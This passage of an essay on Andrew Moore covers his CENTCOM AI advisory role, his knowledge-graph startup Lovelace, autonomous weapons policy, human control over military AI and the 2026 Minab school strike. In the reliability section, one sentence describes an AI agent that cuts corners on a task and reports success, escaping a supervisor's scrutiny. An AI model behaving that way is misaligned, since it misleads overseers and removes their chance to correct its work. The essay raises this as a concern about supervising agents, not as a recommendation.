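Moore's job at CENTCOM gave him a chance to apply his ideas inside a military command. According to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*, he approached the command himself, when it wanted technical talent but had not advertised such a post. He was to advise on AI, robotics, networks and data analytics, help CENTCOM's task forces on unmanned systems, and contribute to the Pentagon's experiments in high-speed data sharing. He told Fox News that he hoped to adapt commercial methods, such as those that predict how much stock a shop will need.

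It is hard to say what he achieved. CENTCOM tested AI in a series of exercises, including Desert Sentry and Digital Falcon Oasis, and CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* credits them with driving its adoption. DefenseScoop's *Centcom aims to be Pentagon’s AI ‘integration testbed’* (2023) reported that the command also tried to involve the eventual users as early as possible. Both practices fit Moore's advice, but CENTCOM was already experimenting with data and drones before he arrived, and it does not appear to have published anything that separates his contribution from other people's. It is also unclear whether or when his appointment ended. His company's 2026 launch announcement lists it without dates, beside two jobs he has left.

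CENTCOM also provides the best evidence that organization was not the only obstacle, because the technology itself was limited. Seven months after Andrew Moore's appointment, Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said that AI's "performance is still quite up and down," according to Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023). Officials regarded AI as one of their less mature technologies. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the command considered using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to summarize the flood of briefings and messages. AFCEA, an association for military communications, described this first attempt as a case where applying such a model did not make sense. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the technology's limits are a weaker objection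 now.

Adoption has become much faster since. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini, and in 2026 American forces used Maven in the war with Iran. The department can evidently get AI to many people quickly, but it is less clear whether it has changed its operations, as Moore asked. A general chatbot does not by itself give its users access to another command's database, and giving one to everybody is fairly close to what Moore meant by putting AI on top of existing systems.

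### Lovelace's answer to the data problem

Moore founded Lovelace in 2023, and the company worked largely out of public view until April 28, 2026. RRE Ventures led its first funding round, which the company announced in May 2025 (Lovelace AI, 2025). The round raised $16.2 million, according to *Engineering Determinism*, a note for the research firm Futurum (Shimmin, 2026). Lovelace's main product, Elemental, sits between a customer's data and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves.

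In SiliconANGLE's *Startup Lovelace targets contextual AI engine at mission-critical use cases* (2026), Moore said that while installing AI in large organizations for Google he could not see how "summarized chat" would solve their serious problems. A chatbot can answer a question about a company's records if another program first finds the relevant documents and adds them to the question. This works well when a document contains the answer, but in an investigation often none does. For example, a bank that wants to know its exposure to a sanctioned shipping company may have to connect the company's subsidiaries, the ships they own, recent voyages and the bank's customers. A language model that reads all these records must find the connections itself, which is expensive, and it may report one that does not exist.

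Gradient Flow's *I talked to Google's former AI head about messy data* explains how Elemental tries to avoid this. Elemental takes in tables, documents, news and satellite images, then performs entity resolution, which means deciding whether records from different sources refer to the same person or thing. "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are probably one company, while two ships with the same name may well be different ships. Elemental stores the results in a knowledge graph, a database that represents facts as links between entities. It also records where each fact came from and what the graph contained at any given time, so that an agent can cite a source for every step of its reasoning.

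Searching such a graph is difficult because one entity can have hundreds of thousands of links, and following every link for two steps can produce billions of paths. Elemental instead treats the search as a probability problem and uses randomized algorithms to estimate which connections are strongest. It returns a ranked list in under a second, but the list is approximate and could omit an important connection. A language model helps build the graph, and ordinary code then does most of the searching.

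In CIO's *Startup tackles knowledge graphs to improve AI accuracy* (2026), Moore described how the product, Elemental, would help with the same problem CENTCOM had raised three years earlier, deciding which ships to board in the Strait of Hormuz. About 500 ships would pass through in the next week, some carrying Iranian weapons. Elemental would compare each ship's history, captain and cargo with market and weather conditions.

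Lovelace (2026) claims "over 99.5% entity accuracy" for the product, but an investigation may depend on many identifications. If each is right with probability 0.995 and the errors are independent, the probability that all n are right is 0.995ⁿ, or about 95 percent for 10 entities and 61 percent for 100. Citations don't always expose this kind of error, because an agent can quote two documents correctly and still be wrong if they are about two different ships.

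Real errors are probably not independent. One mistaken company record could spoil thousands of answers and leave the rest untouched. Smugglers also have a reason to disguise their ships, so the errors may be concentrated among the ships that matter most. The company did not explain in its announcement how it measured the 99.5 percent, or whether it counted a missed match the same as a false one. Shimmin, who was otherwise enthusiastic, wrote that it was "very early days" for Elemental and that maintaining this accuracy while adding a billion facts a week would be a massive challenge.

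Moore's other main claim is that his system costs less to run. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and customers usually pay by the token. Moore says his system can answer investigative questions with roughly 10,000 tokens instead of the 10 million that other methods use. The saving is plausible because the model reads a short list of connected facts instead of many documents, but the figure comes from the company.

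Lovelace's figures for YottaGraph, its graph of public information about the world, do not agree well. In April, CIO reported that it held close to a trillion facts and was growing by about a billion a week. Reaching a trillion at that rate would have taken about 19 years, so most of the facts must have been added in bulk. In June, the company wrote that it had 60 million entities and "billions of facts."

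The best public test of YottaGraph is Lovelace's own. In June, Lovelace (2026) reported that a small language model using only YottaGraph had matched Google's Gemini Deep Research Max on 12 financial and business tasks, at less than 1 percent of the cost. To its credit, the company published its methods and sample reports so that others could check them, but no independent test seems to have appeared. Results on 12 business tasks are also weak evidence that the system can find weapons on ships. And they count against Moore's criticism of language models, because Google's system did equally well by searching the internet. The test supports his claim that a knowledge graph is cheaper, but not his claim that it is more reliable.

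Outside praise also needs some care. R.V. Guha, a Microsoft researcher known for his work on making web data machine-readable, told CIO in April that he had not seen anything quite like Lovelace's system, though he expected it to become normal within a year. By October he had joined the company's advisory board, according to The Agile Brand Guide's list of Lovelace announcements. He may well have joined because he admired the product, but he is no longer independent of the company.

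### Selling what he recommends

Moore has repeatedly advised the government to buy the kind of product he was selling. In his 2022 statement, he promoted Google's Vertex AI by name and said it let data scientists build models five times faster. He also recommended knowledge graphs to the senators, and the next year, before he went to CENTCOM, he founded a company, Lovelace, to build them. Lovelace (2026) announced in August that its advisers included H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and John Donovan, a director of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and that it would focus first on finance and defense.

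None of this shows that Moore broke a rule or that Lovelace sold anything to CENTCOM. He partly addressed the concern in 2022, when he told senators that the Pentagon should build its systems "not on my cloud, necessarily, but on a secure cloud." But Google was one of the few companies that could provide such a cloud, so it stood to gain from the advice even if it did not win every contract.

A better defense of Moore is that he held these views before he had a product to sell. In 2016, as a dean, he urged Congress to support the public Open Knowledge Network. Lohn, who wasn't selling cloud services, agreed in 2022 that old systems were hard to patch and that installing fixes was the slow part. The case for modernizing the Pentagon's systems therefore doesn't depend on trusting Moore, though the case for buying a knowledge graph from Lovelace still does, at least until someone outside the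 company tests one on military data.

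## Human authority, reliability and autonomous weapons

Moore wants people to keep control of AI, but he also argues that some decisions come too fast for them. In his Senate testimony, Moore (2016) addressed this by distinguishing cognitive assistants from autonomous systems. His examples of assistants included a phone that gives directions to the dentist and a robot arm that someone with a spinal cord injury controls from a wheelchair. An autonomous system, he said, might have to act without a person because there is no time to wait for one, as when a car has half a second to react to a collision, or because no one can be reached, as when satellites lose contact with the ground. The satellites must then determine on their own what to observe and how to protect their sensors from attack.

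Moore made a broader claim in March 2018, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with strong ties to the military, launched a task force on AI and national security that he co-chaired. In the CNAS announcement (2018), he said AI systems should empower people instead of replacing them and should keep "ultimate decision authority with the human," and he made no exception for urgent cases.

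### The CNAS task force

The other co-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had founded Project Maven. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, ran the task force. Its members were former officials, academics and executives, including the head of SparkCognition, an AI company that worked for the Air Force and partnered with CNAS on the project.

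Work was more guarded than Moore about human control. At the launch briefing, which Moore did not attend, Work said the Pentagon was "intent on trying to keep humans in the loop" but that some competitors might not want to, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018).

CNAS's staff wrote its reports on AI with advice from the task force. The best documented, *The American AI Century* (2019), called for $25 billion a year in federal AI research by 2025, more visas for skilled workers and controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Only three of its 25 recommendations were listed under norms for AI use. The task force's published advice was therefore much closer to Moore's argument about talent than to his statement about human authority.

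Moore left the task force between September 2018, when Business Insider still described him as co-chair, and August 2021, when CNAS (2021) announced new leaders and no longer listed him. The task force continued until 2023. It is hard to tell how much he influenced its work.

### The argument from speed

At the 2022 hearing on cyberspace, Moore told the Senate Armed Services Committee that defenders must watch for millions of possible attacks every second and "cannot possibly afford to use humans for that." He also asked the senators to imagine a lone drone attacking an American battle fleet after searching a trillion possible paths within a second, including approaches out of the sun or among a flock of seagulls. The drone, which would otherwise seem to have no chance, would have to beat the fleet only in whichever of those trillion situations was worst for the fleet.

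Invented numbers can show why the search matters. If the fleet's defenses would stop all but one in a billion approaches, a drone that picks its path at random will almost certainly fail, but one that can test a trillion paths in advance will find about a thousand that work.

The example assumes that the drone has an accurate model of the fleet's defenses, but the fleet will try to keep it from getting one. The fleet can also run its own searches and behave unpredictably. Moore mentioned poker-playing programs, one of them from CMU, that use game theory to conceal their plans from an opponent who is learning from them. These complications make the contest more even, but it would still move too fast for an officer to approve each countermeasure.

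Speed also makes wars harder to stop. Scharre told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that nobody has good answers for how to control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed. Two automated defenses could respond to each other's mistakes before either government knew that fighting had begun. Moore's argument explains why a country would want such defenses, but he did not tell the senators how to deal with this danger.

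### Four cases

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) distinguish three degrees of human control. With a human "in the loop," the system waits for a person to approve each action. With a human "on the loop," it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop," it acts and nobody can intervene in time.

A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 48 feet in half a second, so when it is about to crash, nobody has time to approve automatic braking or usefully supervise it. People exercise their authority earlier, when they test the car and decide where it may drive.

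In network defense, software can block a suspicious connection immediately, and a person can restore it later. People also decide how readily the software acts. At the 2022 hearing, Horvitz suggested accepting more false alarms in settings where an attack would be especially harmful. This works as long as mistakes are easy to reverse, which is not true of cutting off a hospital's network during an operation.

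Missile defense gives people slightly more time. A missile that flies at 300 meters a second and appears 30 kilometers away will arrive in 100 seconds, long enough for an officer to stop one wrong shot but not to study 20 incoming missiles. Scharre and Horowitz count at least 30 countries that have or are developing human-supervised defenses of this kind. Supervision can still fail. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the planes for missiles. In his 2016 testimony, Moore asked for research on the related problem of how to pass control between people and machines when an operator is overloaded.

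Moore's principle matters most when choosing human targets. There is usually more time to decide, a mistake is irreversible, and the decision may depend on whether someone is a civilian or is trying to surrender. But an enemy can jam the radio link to an armed drone, which leaves it in the same position as Moore's satellites. Its owner must choose whether a drone that loses contact gives up its attack or picks its own targets. Moore does not appear to have said which he would choose.

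Moore's two positions are compatible if "ultimate decision authority" means that people set a system's purpose and limits beforehand. That is the only kind of authority anyone can have over a car in the half second before a crash. But by that definition, a commander who sends out a drone to kill any armed person it finds has also kept ultimate authority, and many people want to ban such weapons.

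### The Pentagon's rule

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In March 2026, ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* still described it as the department's overarching framework. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before deployment. Supervised defenses that protect bases or ships from sudden missile attacks are exempt from this review. The annotated text from CNAS (2023) shows that the directive covers non-lethal weapons and guided munitions that can choose targets, but not cyber operations.

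The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. CENTCOM's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, suggested otherwise in 2023, when she told Fox News that the Pentagon believes a person must always make the final decision. In the same interview, Andrew Moore said he had never heard anyone from the US military suggest that creating autonomous weapons would be a good idea.

He may have described his own conversations accurately, but his remark is a poor guide to policy. The military had operated supervised autonomous defenses for decades and had a formal procedure for approving new autonomous weapons. By January 2026 the Army's think tank had published *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), which sets out principles for using lethal autonomous weapons.

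### NSCAI and a treaty ban

The National Security Commission on AI, on which Moore served, took a clearer position than he did. In its 2021 final report, the commission concluded that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It opposed a global ban because governments had not agreed on a definition, inspectors could not easily verify compliance, and it doubted that Russia and China would obey. But it wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The report was the joint text of 15 commissioners and does not establish Moore's own view of a ban.

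Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the commission's focus on competing with Russia and China would encourage an arms race. Another objection is that a commander who releases an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Governments meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained," according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). That agreement makes someone answerable after an attack without requiring anyone to look at the target beforehand.

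NSCAI was right that a ban would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. But a treaty does not have to ban all autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning those that target people or behave unpredictably and restricting the rest. Ryan Gariepy, a robotics entrepreneur, draws a similar line in FES's *Disarmament in Times of War*, where he says that machines already make some life-and-death decisions in areas without civilians and that the difficulty begins where civilians are present.

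A ban on targeting people would still allow missile defense. It would therefore prohibit little of what Moore's argument from speed shows to be necessary, since his examples concern drones and computer attacks.

### Can people rely on the machine?

Human authority also depends on whether people can tell when a system is wrong. In June 2016, CMU and the White House held a workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control for AI, one of several that preceded the White House's reports on AI that fall. Moore cited those reports in his November testimony, in which he called for a "science of safety, dependability, and trust." Engineers normally check a program against a fixed description of what it should do. This does not fully work for a system that learns, because its behavior depends on its data and may change after the test. Moore asked for new methods and for places to try them out.

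Moore was less worried about machines with plans of their own. When senators asked about long-term risks at the 2016 hearing, he compared AI systems to "idiot savants" that could search only the space people gave them, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. But a system that searches very well can still be dangerous if people have described the space badly, and an enemy can exploit the gaps. Lohn warned senators in 2022 that changing a few pixels can make a system misidentify an object, and that similar tricks might direct drones to the wrong targets.

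In 2019, while Moore ran its AI division, Google Cloud released Explainable AI to make its models easier to check. These tools estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. One method averages an input's effect over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. For example, a model might give an ordinary ship a 0.1 probability of smuggling, a ship with an odd detour 0.4, one with a suspicious owner 0.3, and one with both 0.9. The detour adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.45. The owner's score is 0.35, and the two scores add up to the total rise of 0.8.

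These scores show an officer what the model relied on, but not that the ownership record is five years old or that the model has learned a false pattern. Moore was aware that automatic checks have limits. He told Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, that it made him "really angry" when people claimed an automatic system could check for ethical problems.

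AI agents are harder to supervise because they choose many of their own steps. If an agent cuts corners on a task and reports success, a supervisor who trusts the report will see no reason to step in.

### Google's principles and the Maven protests

Moore had to apply his views on human judgment at a company that was divided over military work. In 2018 news leaked that Google was helping Project Maven analyze drone footage. AI News (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding that Google stop and promise never to build "warfare technology." About a dozen employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published seven AI principles and a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but it kept the option of selling the military other services, such as email and data storage.

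Google announced Moore's hiring that September, and his partnership with Work immediately caused controversy. One former employee told Business Insider that the hire was "like a punch in the face" to those who had signed the petition. The article also quoted a 2017 talk in which Moore said it was now practical to watch almost the whole world with autonomous drones, but added that he wasn't saying anyone would want to. The protesters still had reason to doubt that he shared their objection to military work.

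Google Cloud was setting up reviews under the principles before Moore arrived. The philosopher Shannon Vallor began helping with them in July 2018, according to Google Research's *Shannon Vallor*. Moore ran a division that used these reviews. He told Kahn about two committees of engineers, managers and social scientists. "Iced Tea" examined general products that many customers could use, and "Lemonaid" examined systems that a single customer had requested.

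The committees considered a product's possible misuse as well as its purpose. Software that checks whether factory workers wear safety equipment could also help managers block a union or help a repressive government track dissidents, so Google was wary of building it. Google turned down a customer who wanted to judge callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, because the results might be biased by race or ethnicity. Moore did not raise this concern when he told the Senate in 2016 about CMU's work on profiling people from their voices, so he had apparently become more cautious since then. These examples come from Moore, who did not say how many projects the committees examined or rejected.

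In February 2025, two years after Moore left, Google removed the weapons pledge. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* identified a commercial motive, citing a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that Google shares with other companies. Both motives are plausible. The pledge lasted less than seven years, and employees had no way to enforce it.

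### The Minab school strike

The war with Iran in 2026 tested whether human approval protects civilians when AI speeds up targeting. A commission of the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that American forces had used AI in military operations in Iran and Venezuela. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, by then a targeting and intelligence system built by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

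Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the cause remains uncertain. There is no evidence that Moore had any part in the strike.

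A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Officers may have reviewed many of the targets days or weeks earlier, so these averages don't measure how long anyone spent on the school. But they show how easily a faster system can turn approval into a formality unless commanders add reviewers or limit the number of strikes.

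If the press accounts are right, keeping a human in the loop was not enough. A person who approves a target based on an old record has the final say but may not know what the building is used for now. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, discussed this danger with ChinaTalk in March 2026. The introduction to the interview describes the real risk as less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards." Moore's proposals on data could help, since combining databases might reveal that a building has become a school, and citations like those Lovelace provides could show how old a record is. But both help only if someone has the time to check and the power to stop the strike.

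### Extinction and superhuman AI

Moore does not appear to have published an estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a plan for controlling systems that are generally more capable than people. When he told senators about "superhuman" AI in 2022, he meant the ability to search enormous numbers of alternatives. In his 2016 testimony, he wrote that deep learning could lead beyond single-task programs to general AI, but also that AI systems "may always have limitations" and would therefore need to work with humans.

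Moore's nearest public comment on extinction risk from AI came at a Pittsburgh conference in 2024. He said he got frustrated when people on both coasts "really overstate the capabilities or the consequences" of AI, which he prefers to call "engineering automation," and he thought Silicon Valley was much guiltier of this than Pittsburgh. His stated complaint was that exaggeration confuses investors and the public, and Technical.ly's report of the remark (2024) did not mention extinction, so the remark does not show that he denies the risk.

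Moore still prefers to talk about AI as an assistant. In 2026 he told the Pittsburgh Technology Council that he wanted to "showcase where AI is unambiguously useful," such as in flood response or financial investigations, where it can give people the context to make better decisions faster. This assumes that the person understands the problem well enough to judge the advice. That assumption was reasonable for the "idiot savants" of 2016 but becomes weaker as AI systems take on work that their supervisors cannot check.
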